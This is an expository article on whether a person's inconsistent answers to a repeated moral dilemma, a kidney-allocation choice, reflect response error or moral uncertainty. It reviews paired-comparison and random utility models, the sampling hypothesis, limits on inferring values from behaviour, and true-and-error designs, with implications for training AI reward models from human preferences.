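# Treating a person's inconsistent moral answers as noise or as moral uncertainty

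## What a changed answer could mean

People often give different answers to the same moral question when they face it more than once, even if nothing relevant has changed. Anyone who builds an AI system from human judgments has to decide how to interpret these differences. A changed answer may be a mistake that departs from the person's steady view, or it may show that the person is unsure what is right. Other explanations are also possible.

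An example helps distinguish the possible meanings of a changed answer. Two patients need a kidney, and only one kidney is available. Patient A would gain ten years of life from the transplant, has one elderly dependent, has waited five years and is underweight. Patient B would gain twenty years, has no dependents, has waited three years and is obese. The pair comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, in which Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) showed such pairs to the same people in up to ten sessions over two weeks, varying only the order of presentation. Suppose one participant sees the pair ten times and gives the kidney to A seven times and to B three times. This participant is hypothetical but realistic. On each of the three most divisive pairs in the larger of the paper's two studies, between three and seven of about fifty participants chose their favorite roughly 70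 to 80% of the time.

The split matters because choices like these are training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers start with a language model that can follow instructions, collect people's choices between pairs of outputs, and use those choices to fit a reward model that scores any output (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). They then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. The usual reward model converts the gap between two scores into a probability. In the notation of *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the chance that people prefer output 1 to output 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the outputs' scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a gap of about 0.85 gives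 70%.

A developer would probably never see the split. Boerstler and colleagues point out that surveys of moral preferences for AI almost always ask each question once, so a developer who surveyed our participant on a single day would have a 30% chance of recording B and no sign that A was the more usual answer. Leaving out the questions on which people waver would not help much, since answers to close questions carry the most information about where a person draws the line. Some datasets hold several votes on one pair, but from different people. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that common training methods treat a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote. Lambert lists as an open question whether disagreement among annotators should count as noise or as a signal. The same question arises when one person's answers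 disagree, but it has been studied less.

### Two ways to count changed answers

Response stability is the share of a person's answers to one repeated question that match that person's most frequent answer. If seven out of ten match, response stability is 70% and response instability is the remaining 30%. The flip rate is the chance that two answers by the same person to the same question differ. Suppose our participant chooses between A and B, picking A with probability 0.7 each time, independently of earlier answers. Two answers differ when A comes first and B second, or the other way round, so the flip rate is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, or 42%, compared with an instability of 30%. Under the same assumptions, a person with response instability q has a flip rate of 2q(1 − q).

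| Split | Response instability | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 0% | 0% |
| 90/10 | 10% | 18% |
| 85/15 | 15% | 25.5% |
| 80/20 | 20% | 32% |
| 70/30 | 30% | 42% |
| 60/40 | 40% | 48% |
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% |

(The flip rates here treat the split as the person's standing odds. Among the ten actual answers in the kidney case, 21 of the 45 possible pairs differ, which is 47%.)

The measures are easy to confuse, partly because authors use the word "instability" for both. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, write that for at least 75 years about 25% of survey respondents have given different answers when asked the same question twice. They call this instability, but it is a flip rate. According to the trade publication PPC Land, a respondent scores one if the two answers differ and zero if they match. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*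 (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rate for surveys in which people choose between two profiles with randomly assigned attributes. Respondents who saw an identical choice moments later picked the same profile only about 75% of the time. A flip rate of 25% converts to an instability of about 15%, in the middle of the 10 to 18% range that Boerstler and colleagues found for controversial kidney pairs. Without the conversion, 25% looks much worse than their results.

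A flip rate can be reliably converted into response instability only for one person, or for a group whose members all waver equally. If half the respondents in a survey never change their answer and the other half toss a coin, the average flip rate and the average instability are both 25%. If everyone wavered equally, the same flip rate would mean an instability of only about 15%, so a published flip rate of 25% is compatible with an average instability anywhere in that range. Measured stability also depends on the number of repetitions. It cannot fall below 50%, because the more frequent answer always makes up at least half, and chance pushes it higher in short series. Someone who tossed a fair coin ten times would come out about 62% stable on average.

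### The person's doubt and the AI's doubt

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a moral credence is someone's confidence in a moral claim or theory. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, give a formal version that follows the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. Each moral theory assigns every available action a choiceworthiness, a number measuring how good the action is according to that theory. A credence function then divides a total weight of 1 among the theories. Our participant might put 0.7 on the view that dependents and time spent waiting should decide who gets the kidney, and 0.3 on the view that years of life gained should. Szabo and Modgil mostly use credences for the share of a population that backs each theory, but they also mention using them for an individual's confidence, which is the only sense that fits the kidney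 case.

Someone whose credence is divided in this way is morally uncertain, or unsure what is right or valuable. Uncertainty about the facts is different but can produce the same answers. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed twenty members of the American public about kidney choices, including pairs from the earlier study. Several wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their judgment. A participant who imagines A's dependent as frail on Monday and healthy on Thursday can switch from A to B without changing their moral views.

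The AI, or whoever trains it, is separately uncertain about what the person thinks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats the reward as a hidden quantity with a probability distribution that depends on the preference data, and recommends caution or human review where that distribution is wide. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, developers using the original form of learning from human feedback trained several reward predictors, measured uncertainty by how much the predictors disagreed, and asked people about the comparisons with the most disagreement.

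Either the AI or the person can be in doubt when the other has little doubt. After a single answer from someone with a firm view, the AI may be quite unsure what that view is, though the person has no doubt. More answers reduce the AI's doubt but not necessarily the person's. After a thousand answers from someone who is torn, the AI can know to within a few points that the odds are 70/30, while the person is as torn as before.

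### Six readings of the same ten answers

The most familiar reading is that the person has a settled view and sometimes answers in error. A response error, or noise, is an answer that departs from the view the person holds at that moment. Clayton and colleagues formalize one version as "swapping error," in which the respondent has a true preference but reports the opposite with some probability below one half. On this reading, the participant favors A throughout but loses track three times of which column describes which patient. The swapping probability would be around 0.3.

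Graded credence attributes the variation to the participant's moral beliefs. For example, the participant might be 70% confident that A's dependent and longer wait outweigh B's extra years, and answer each time from whichever view feels more compelling that day. A credence of 0.7 does not by itself produce seven As out of ten, since a person who always backed the likelier view would answer A every time. Predicting the frequency of answers from a degree of belief takes an extra assumption about how people choose, which formal choice models provide. A steady answer doesn't rule out doubt either. One interviewee, faced with the same trade-off of ten years and a dependent against twenty years and no dependent, chose A and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

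Someone may also have no serious doubt and simply find the patients about equal. Strength of preference is how much better one option seems than the other on the person's own scale. In near-indifference it is close to zero, so a participant who very slightly favors A can pick B because of a passing mood or the order of the rows. Another interviewee said of that trade-off that "the positives and negatives cancel each other out here" and went by time on the waiting list. Boerstler and colleagues observe that an indifferent person can pick different patients on different days while following one consistent strategy, though they add that the patients themselves will not be indifferent.

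Incomplete preferences look similar to indifference in a person's answers. Here neither patient is the better choice, but they are not equally good either, because the participant finds no common scale for a dependent's loss and ten years of life. The participant ticks a box because the form requires it. Improving one option slightly shows the difference. If A and B are exactly equal, one more year of life for B should make B the better choice. If they are incomparable, there may still be no better choice after the extra year. An interviewee comparing one child losing a parent with two children losing a parent came close to describing incomparability, saying "I don't know how I feel about weighing sort of that against each other."

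The participant may also be randomizing the answers on purpose, perhaps to spread risk or to be fair. For example, a participant who thinks that A has the stronger claim but that B deserves some chance too might give B the kidney in three sessions out of ten. None of those three answers would be an error, and the participant may have no doubt about what is right.

Finally, the participant may really have changed their mind. They may have chosen A in the first seven sessions, then thought harder about the ten extra years and chosen B in the last three. In that case the order of the answers matters as much as the count, and an AI that learned the majority answer would learn a view the participant has given up. Some shifts like this happened during the interviews. One person who had dismissed working hours after the transplant as irrelevant began to use them as a sign of quality of life, "even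 though I said that shouldn't matter". But not every trend over time is a change of mind. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found that some participants relied on fewer patient features in later sessions, but could not tell whether these people had worked out what mattered to them or had just got tired.

### Showing the participant both answers

The count of seven to three fits all six readings. They differ more in what should happen if a researcher shows the participant both answers and asks them to explain. Keswani and colleagues suggest something close to this for some unstable participants, with the AI aligned to their current preferences while pointing out their inconsistencies.

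| Reading | Expected reaction to seeing both answers |
|---|---|
| Error over a settled view | Disowns the choices of B as slips and keeps A without hesitation |
| Graded credence | Stands by the reasons on both sides, leans to A if pressed, and reports doubt about which reasons should win |
| Near-indifference | Sees little to reconcile; one more year of life for B could settle it |
| Incomplete preferences | Declines to rank the patients or to call them equal; one more year for B need not help |
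| Deliberate randomization | Defends the mixture and may prefer a lottery to a fixed choice |
| Real change of mind | Gives up the earlier answers, keeps the later ones and offers a reason for the switch |

Some of these reactions would be hard to tell apart. A participant torn between two moral views and one who finds the patients incomparable may both say "I don't know". Asking whether they think there is a right answer they have not yet found would help, because the torn participant should be more likely to say yes. People may also call an answer a slip because a slip is less embarrassing than a contradiction. More than one of the six can apply to the same person, who might be close to indifference and also misread a column.

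Asking people to reconcile their inconsistent answers can change their view. Two people in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* changed their opinion on whether dependents matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. A participant who looks at both answers and settles firmly on A may be reporting the view behind all ten choices, or one they have just formed.

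## Random utility models and what a choice frequency can reveal

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone explained mathematically why one observer gives different verdicts when comparing the same two things on different occasions. His examples were weights, shades of gray and samples of handwriting. Each look at a specimen produces an impression on an internal scale, and the impression varies from one look to the next. Thurstone defined the scale so that the impressions of any one specimen follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution. The center of that distribution is the specimen's scale value, S. The standard deviation, σ, measures how much the impression fluctuates, and is large for an ambiguous specimen. The observer picks whichever specimen produces the higher impression on that occasion.

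Thurstone's law connects these quantities to the observed proportion of choices:

S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here x₁₂ is the observed proportion converted into standard deviations of a normal curve (0 for 50%, about 0.52 for 70%), and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. r is positive when a generous mood lifts both impressions, and negative when one fine specimen makes the other look worse by contrast.

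Suppose the scale is the strength of a patient's claim to the kidney, and our participant picks A 70% of the time. If both impressions fluctuate equally and independently, A's claim is ahead by 0.74σ. If r is 0.5 instead, the lead is only 0.52σ. So we can infer the size of the lead from the frequency only relative to the fluctuation, and only if we assume a value for r. Thurstone knew that one pair was not enough to determine these quantities. Even assuming r was the same for every pair, he needed all ten pairs among five specimens to have more equations than unknowns.

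Thurstone soon applied the model to a moral question. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he gave 266 students at the University of Chicago all 171 pairs of nineteen offenses, from vagrancy to homicide, and asked which offense in each pair was more serious. Students who found two offenses equally serious had to pick one. The model fit the answers well. For example, the fitted values implied that 83% of students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did.

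But the model describes one student going through the list several hundred times, whereas Thurstone had one answer per pair from each of 266 students. He called substituting many students for one a weak point in his argument. The students could each have held firm views and disagreed with one another, and the proportions would have looked the same.

### The Bradley-Terry model and Luce's rule

The formula in the usual reward model is a close relative of Thurstone's. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces it to work on chess by Ernst Zermelo in 1929. Bradley and Milton Terry proposed it again in 1952, and it now carries their names. Each option has a positive "worth" π, and the chance of choosing A over B is

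P(A over B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

Worths of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B give A a 70% chance of being chosen. If u is the natural logarithm of π, the same formula becomes 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)), which is the reward model's logistic function. The gap between u_A and u_B that yields 70% is then ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Bradley found that this model and Thurstone's simplest version give very similar results in practice.

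Both models place every option on a single scale. In Bradley's experience with food tests, this usually worked, and when it failed, one of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked. A single scale may fail more often for moral dilemmas, since one patient may have a dependent and the other none.

Bradley also gives a small example of how pooling can hide differences between people. Two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, judging each pair of diets five times. The first taster chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven of ten. Their different preferences nearly cancelled out in the pooled counts for the three diets, which were 8, 12 and 10 and suggest that neither taster cared much.

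In 1959 R. Duncan Luce extended the ratio to any number of options. Under his choice rule, the probability of choosing an option is its value divided by the sum of all the options' values. If A has a value of 7 and B a value of 3, the rule predicts that B is chosen 30% of the time. Adding a third patient, C, who matches A in every relevant way, lowers the prediction for B to 18%, with 41% each for A and C. But if our participant chose B on the days when years of life seemed to matter most, adding C should not change those choices, and B should still get 30%. Luce's rule therefore fits error around a single scale better than it fits movement between moral views.

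These are all random utility models, in which each option's value has a random part. In the notation of *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues, 2025), a person chooses x over y when u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0, where u is the stable part of the value and ε is an error term. A normal ε gives Thurstone's model, and a logistic ε gives the models of Bradley and Luce. With either, reversals become more common as the gap u(x) − u(y) shrinks. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call this a strength-of-preference effect and note that psychologists have documented it for over a century, starting with tasks such as judging which of two lines is longer.

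### Where the randomness enters

A simpler model replaces the error added to the utility gap with a constant lapse rate. The person has a settled view but, on a fixed share of trials, pays no attention and answers at random. The lapse rate is the same for close calls and obvious ones.

Another approach lets the preferences themselves vary. Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, treated a person as having a set of complete rankings, each with its own probability. Braga, in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, uses a later version by the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, in which the person draws a ranking for each decision. In this model no answer is an error, because each one matches the ranking the person has at that moment.

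A model that adds random errors to fixed utilities can predict the same choices as one that redraws the person's preferences each time. Each draw of the errors ranks the options, so drawing rankings directly, with suitable probabilities, produces the same choice frequencies. Treating the stable part of the utility as the person's real view and the rest as noise is a matter of interpretation. The models make different predictions only if the modeler restricts them, for instance by ruling out rankings that no sensible moral view would support.

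Redrawn preferences can also make majority answers misleading. Suppose a participant has three rankings of patients A, B and C, each with a chance of one in three: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. The participant prefers A to B two-thirds of the time, B to C two-thirds of the time, and C to A two-thirds of the time. An AI that recorded the majority answer to each question would infer circular preferences, though none of the three rankings is circular. If the participant draws a new ranking for every question, their answers to the three questions will form a circle one time in three.

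Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, constructs two examples to show how little the proportions reveal. In both, a person answers the three questions a hundred times, with majorities of about two-thirds that run in a circle. Every set of three answers fits a consistent ranking in one example and is circular in the other. Only the combinations of answers within each round distinguish the two people, so Birnbaum favors experiments that record combinations and include paired repetitions. He prefers a model in which people have fixed preferences within a block of questions and make independent errors, though their preferences may change between blocks. He judges that it fits the available data, which come from choices between gambles, better than a model in which every answer is independent of the others.

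### Four ways to reach 70%

Here, the participant's 70/30 split means long-run odds, so chance variation in a short series doesn't matter. Each of the following people chooses A 70% of the time.

| Model | What is going on | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Constant lapse | Settled view that A should get the kidney; random answering on 60% of trials | 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 |
| Error added to a utility gap | A is better by ln(7/3), about 0.85, in units of the noise | 1 / (1 + 3/7) = 0.7 |
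| Redrawn preferences | The ranking of the moment favors A on 70% of occasions | 0.7 |
| Sampling from a credence | Credence of 0.7 that A should get the kidney; one draw from it per answer | 0.7 |

A mixture model also gives 70% if the participant answers at random on a fifth of trials and otherwise follows the logistic model with a gap of ln 3, or about 1.1.

Repeating this question more times would not help choose between the four models, but changing it might. Suppose B would gain only ten years from the transplant, the same as A. Leaving weight aside, A now does at least as well as B on every feature. Someone with a constant lapse rate would still choose B 30% of the time. In the logistic model, B's share would fall as the gap widened but would never reach zero. If the participant had chosen B only on days when years of life seemed decisive, B's share should drop to almost zero.

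A participant who samples from a credence would also stop choosing B after this change. Changing the question therefore does little to distinguish someone who is always 70% sure of one view from someone who is fully convinced of it on most days and of the other view on the rest. The two would report different levels of confidence on a given day, because the first is always morally uncertain and the second never feels any doubt.

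### Why frequency need not equal credence

A participant who always acts on the view they find likelier gives the same answer every time, whether their credence in that view is 0.51, 0.7 or 1. Choice frequency can also differ from credence when more is at stake on one view than on the other. Suppose a participant has a credence of 0.9 that dependents and waiting time should decide, a view on which A is better by 1 unit, and a credence of 0.1 that years of life should decide, a view on which B is better by 9 units. The expected advantage is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for A and 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for B. If the participant goes by expected value, the patients tie, and any small symmetrical error splits the choices 50/50. An AI that read this frequency as a credence would record 0.5 for someone whose credence in the first view is 0.9.

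A person can even choose one option more often while thinking the other is more likely to be right. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.7 that giving the kidney to B is better by 1, and a credence of 0.3 that giving it to A is better by about 5.2. The expected gap is 0.85 in A's favor, so with logistic error this person chooses A 70% of the time.

These calculations assume that the participant can measure the stakes under both views in the same units. A person with incomplete preferences cannot, so their expected values have no clear meaning.

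### Answering from a small sample of one's beliefs

Matching answers to credence looks like a poor policy. If the participant's credences are accurate, always picking the likelier view is right 70% of the time, while picking each view in proportion to its credence is right only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. According to the sampling hypothesis, people might do it anyway because they cannot weigh everything they believe at once, so they call to mind one or a few possibilities, each with a chance equal to its probability, and answer based on those.

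Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, worked out how many samples a person should take. In their model a person facing two options draws k samples and picks the option that most of them favor. For a credence of 0.7, the model gives these frequencies:

| Samples per answer | Chance of choosing A at credence 0.7 | Credence that would produce a 70% frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.70 |
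| 3 | 78% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 84% | 0.61 |

If a person answers by drawing a single sample from their beliefs, the frequency of a choice equals their credence in it, but if they draw three or more and go with the majority, the frequency overstates their confidence. A participant who thinks longer, and so draws more samples, will therefore look more certain even if their credence is the same. An AI would have to know how much thought went into each answer to infer a credence from a frequency.

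Most of the benefit comes from the first sample. If all probabilities are equally likely, a random guesser is right 50% of the time, a person who draws one sample 67%, a person who draws three 70%, and a perfect reasoner 75%. Because samples take time, Vul and colleagues calculate that a single sample is best over a long run of decisions when acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample and the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one. Extra samples help most at probabilities around 0.7.

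Their paper is a theoretical analysis that draws on different kinds of evidence. In one study, people predicted everyday quantities, such as the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The spread of answers across people closely matched the spread of real baking times. In another study, more than a hundred people learned to sort objects into two categories. On average, their answers matched a model that weighed every possible sorting rule, but each person seemed to be using only one or a few rules.

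Both results compare different people, so they share the weakness Thurstone saw in his own data. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei made the same objection to the baking-time study, whose predictions reflect averages over many individuals. They reproduced its results with a simple rule of thumb in which each person has access only to a small sample. Such a person need not have a full range of beliefs to draw from.

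Evidence from one person's repeated guesses is more relevant to the kidney case. Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people to estimate the same obscure facts more than once. According to a summary by Vul and colleagues, the errors in one person's guesses were independent, as they would be if each guess were a separate draw from a range of beliefs. This supports the sampling hypothesis for factual estimates.

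The case for extending it to moral answers is weaker. Researchers can check whether the errors of two factual guesses are independent by comparing the guesses with the true number, but they can't do this with moral answers. Thurstone made a similar point in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, writing that the proportions in his law are "merely proportions of similar judgments" and cannot be proportions of correct ones. Some of the variation in kidney choices could still come from factual sampling, if a participant's picture of A's dependent changes from day to day. The evidence from factual guesses applies fairly directly to that part.

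Unequal stakes cause a further problem. In the two-option model every right answer is worth the same, but moral views can disagree about how much is at stake. Suppose the participant has a credence of 0.9 that A is better by 1 and 0.1 that B is better by 9, and the samples carry these values. How often this person chooses A then depends on the number of samples per answer, even though their moral beliefs stay the same. With one sample, they choose A 90% of the time. With five, a single sample favoring B outweighs the other four, so they choose A only when all five favor it, which happens 59% of the time. With a very large number of samples, the split approaches 50/50.

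*Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity* goes further and proposes that a subjective probability is a propensity to sample. A credence of 0.7 would then be a tendency to draw one possibility 70% of the time. Frequency and credence would be equal by definition for answers based on one sample, but extra samples or unequal stakes would still affect how often a person gives each answer.

### Behavior alone cannot separate values from errors

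All the models so far assume something about how people get from what they value to what they choose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that we cannot infer this assumption from behavior. The paper models a person as a reward function, R, which specifies how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, p, which turns R into behavior and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, π = p(R), and wants to recover R.

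This is impossible without further assumptions. A planner that ignores its input and always outputs π produces the same behavior from any reward function, so every reward function fits the behavior. This holds even if the AI knows exactly what the person would do, so more observation doesn't help. The AI also has no safe policy, because for any policy it follows, some reward function that fits the behavior makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

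Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some of the simplest explanations are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair of planner and reward function. In one of the simplest pairs for the kidney choices, the participant has no preferences and just happens to answer this way. In another, the participant wants exactly the seven As and three Bs they chose, and made no mistakes. In a third, the participant wanted the opposite every time and always failed. More generally, any plausible pair has a counterpart of about the same complexity in which both the values and the planner are reversed.

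This part of the result is less secure than the one-line proof. Program length depends on the programming language, and the argument works only for a "reasonable" one, which nobody has defined precisely. The claim that the plausible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing to how detailed human biases are and how long researchers have failed to find a simple theory of them.

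Even so, the result exposes an assumption in the familiar noise models. The swapping-error model of Clayton and colleagues assumes that the chance of a swap is below one half. This is very plausible, but it is not inferred from the answers. Without it, the kidney answers would fit just as well with a participant who prefers B but reports the opposite 70% of the time.

Asking the participant which answers were mistakes does not solve the problem, because the reply is more behavior to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's assessments of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. They also cite an experiment by the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

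Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which values are likely or what counts as approximately rational. The most common is noisy rationality, which assumes that people are exponentially more likely to choose better options and leads to the logistic model. Other researchers assume specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate them together with the preferences. A more flexible method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest using people's judgments about one another's mistakes, because people often agree in these judgments and so must share some assumptions.

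The two assumptions lead to different conclusions about the participant who chooses A 70% of the time. Under noisy rationality, the participant prefers A by 0.85 units, and the choices of B are errors. If people answer from a single sample of their beliefs, the participant has a credence of 0.7 that A is right and made no errors. A thousand more answers in the same proportion would make an AI more confident in whichever conclusion follows from the assumption its designers chose.

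## Repeated-question designs that separate error from changing views

The timing of a person's answers can rule out some explanations of a 70/30 split. If our participant has a settled view and occasionally slips, two answers given half an hour apart should differ about as often as two given a week apart. If the participant holds one view this week and another the next, answers from the same sitting should mostly agree.

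Michael Birnbaum and his collaborators designed experiments in which participants answer the same question twice in each session, with many other questions in between, and return for more sessions. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) distinguishes true changes of preference from errors. A true change is a change in how a person evaluates, weighs or combines the information. Errors include misreading or misremembering something, combining the information wrongly and pressing the wrong button. The true-and-error model assumes that true preferences can change between sessions but not within one, so if a person gives two different answers to the same question in one session, at least one must be an error.

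### How the model works

Let p be the probability that the participant truly prefers A in a given session, and e the probability that any one answer is an error. In the simplest version, which Birnbaum (2013) sets out in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, e is below one half, is the same whichever patient the participant truly prefers, and applies independently to each answer. The two answers in a session then have these probabilities:

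P(AA) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e)

P(BB) = pe² + (1 − p)(1 − e)²

A participant who answers A twice either truly prefers A and made no errors, or truly prefers B and made two. A participant who gives one answer of each kind made exactly one error, whichever option they truly prefer. The middle formula therefore does not include p, and the flip rate within sessions is enough to calculate the error rate.

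Suppose the participant answers A twice in 57% of sessions, B twice in 25%, and once each way in 18%. Solving 2e(1 − e) = 0.18 gives e = 0.1. Subtracting the third formula from the first gives P(AA) − P(BB) = (2p − 1)(1 − 2e), so 0.32 = 0.8(2p − 1) and p = 0.7. The participant truly prefers A in 70% of sessions and gets one answer in ten wrong. A makes up only 66% of all answers because errors move the split toward 50/50.

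If a participant's true preference never changes, two answers differ 18% of the time, both within and between sessions. If the participant draws a new true preference for every session, the rate within a session is still 18%, but answers from different sessions differ 2 × 0.66 × 0.34 ≈ 45% of the time. Moral views probably last longer than one session. If the true preference differs between two sessions with probability d, answers from those sessions differ with probability 0.18 + 0.64d, so a 10% chance of a change gives 24%.

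The total number of answers for each option doesn't show any of this. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency to test models*, invented two people, Jane and Joe, who choose between a better and a worse gamble twice in each of twenty blocks. A block corresponds to a session in the model, though one visit can include several blocks. Jane picks the worse gamble in 13 of 40 answers and Joe in 12 of 40.

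Over twenty blocks, Jane picks the worse gamble both times in two blocks and once in nine. Her estimated error rate is 0.34, at which someone who always preferred the better gamble would pick the worse one both times in about two blocks of twenty. Her answers are therefore consistent with a settled preference for the better gamble. Joe picks the worse gamble both times in four blocks and once in four. His estimated error rate is 0.11, which would produce a double error in about 1% of blocks, so the model's estimate is that he truly preferred the worse gamble in about 24% of them. Twenty blocks is a small sample, however, and Joe's four mixed blocks are compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.32.

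The model can also fail to fit a person's answers. It implies that A followed by B should be as common as B followed by A, and that fewer than half of the blocks should contain mixed answers. Jake, another of Birnbaum and Bahra's invented people, breaks both rules because he gives mixed answers in sixteen of twenty blocks, fourteen of them in the same order.

### Error rates in choices between gambles

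Real answers to questions about gambles can closely resemble the worked example. Birnbaum fitted the model to data from 327 people who each made the same ten choices between gambles twice. For one pair, 55% chose the safer gamble both times, 23% chose the riskier one both times and 22% switched, which gives e = 0.12 and p = 0.72. If every answer had been an independent draw with the same odds for everyone, about 45% would have switched. Error rates for the ten pairs ranged from 0.04 to 0.13.

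But each person took part in one session, so p here is the share of people who truly preferred the safer gamble. The high agreement between first and second answers could come entirely from stable differences between people, a problem Thurstone also had with his 266 students. The agreement does not show whether any of the people in this study would have changed their mind by the following week.

In their own experiments, Birnbaum and Bahra had 102 students work through blocks of choices during two visits a week apart, and fitted the model to each student separately. In one choice, the first urn held 90 tickets worth $96, 5 worth $14 and 5 worth $12. The second held 85 tickets worth $96, 5 worth $90 and 10 worth $12. The first urn gave at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. Each block contained this choice and another like it. The median error rate was 0.17, and the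 median probability of truly preferring the worse urn was 0.88.

"Error" in this model therefore excludes mistakes that a person makes consistently. A student who picks the worse urn every time has an error rate of zero. Likewise, if a kidney participant misunderstood the waiting-time column throughout a session, the preference based on that misunderstanding would count as their true preference for that session.

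The simplest version also assumes that errors are equally likely whichever option the person truly prefers. Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018), in *TEMAP2.R*, relaxed this assumption, reasoning that someone in a risk-seeking mood might also be careless. In their data from 107 people, who each answered two related questions about gambles twice, error rates were about 0.12 to 0.13, and allowing them to depend on the true preference barely improved the fit. With a single repeated question, though, the relaxed model has too many unknowns to determine p. The 57/18/25 split fits any p from about 0.54, if the participant errs only when truly preferring B, to about 0.76, if only when truly preferring A.

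### The dispute over independent answers

Birnbaum developed much of this argument in a dispute with Michel Regenwetter and his colleagues. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) tested whether people's preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. They had 18 people choose between gambles 800 times in one sitting, with each of the main pairs appearing twenty times. Their statistical test treated the twenty answers to a pair as independent draws with constant odds. If that is right, a researcher can ignore the order and grouping of the answers and use only the totals.

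Birnbaum reanalyzed part of the data and found that 15 of the 18 people gave more similar answers in rounds closer together in time. Independent draws should not show this pattern. Regenwetter's group replied in Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), *Reply*, by counting how often each person's answer to a pair changed from one presentation to the next and comparing the count with what independent draws would produce. Only about 3% of 540 such tests rejected independence, no more than chance would explain. They also showed by simulation that Birnbaum's tests had unreliable false-alarm rates, and pointed out that no participant failed those tests on all three sets of gambles.

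In his response, Birnbaum extended the analysis to all three sets and found the same drift in 42 of 54 cases, compared with about half expected if answers were independent. He also cited experiments he ran with Bahra in which 18 of 136 people reversed all twenty of their choices between two blocks. If answers were independent, this would happen less than once in a million times for any one pair of blocks.

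Birnbaum has the better case here, at least for some people. Each of the 540 tests used only twenty answers, so most of them could easily have failed to detect a slow drift, and complete reversals are very hard to explain as independent draws. In *Risky decision making*, a later experiment with gambles, people chose the worse option much less often as the study went on, which also violates independence and looks like learning.

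Cha and colleagues' second objection is harder to answer. The researcher decides where one block ends and the next begins, and the participant doesn't know. In Regenwetter's experiment, some pairs came up for the second time before others had appeared once, so it would be strange if preferences changed only between blocks. Without the assumption that preferences are fixed within a block, Cha and colleagues argue, the model can fit any data. Birnbaum grants that the model may be only approximate, because people might change their preferences at any point. He answers that once the boundaries are set, data can still contradict it, as Jake's answers do. He is right, but passing the test does not show that the flips within a block were errors, which Birnbaum and Wan themselves call a simplifying assumption.

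### When doubt counts as error

The assumption matters most for someone who is morally uncertain. Suppose our participant has a steady credence of 0.7 that A should get the kidney and samples from it independently for each answer. The two answers in a session will be AA 49% of the time, mixed 42% and BB 9%. Fitting the model gives p = 1 and e = 0.3, which would mean that the participant always truly prefers A and answers wrongly 30% of the time.

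More sessions would not correct this, because a person who was settled on A and slipped 30% of the time would produce the same pattern. Birnbaum himself noted this equivalence and suggested that which model seems simpler may be a matter of taste. But the choice between them matters when an AI has to decide whether the person is in doubt.

The table shows what the model would report for five hypothetical participants.

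| Participant | AA | Mixed | BB | Fitted p | Fitted e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A in 70% of sessions and B in the rest; 10% slips | 57% | 18% | 25% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Credence in A of 0.9 in 70% of sessions and 0.1 in the rest; fresh draw for each answer | 57% | 18% | 25% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Always prefers A; 30% slips | 49% | 42% | 9% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Steady credence in A of 0.7; fresh draw for each answer | 49% | 42% | 9% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
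| Steady credence in A of 0.7; repeats the first answer from memory in half of sessions | 59.5% | 21% | 19.5% | 0.76 | 0.12 |

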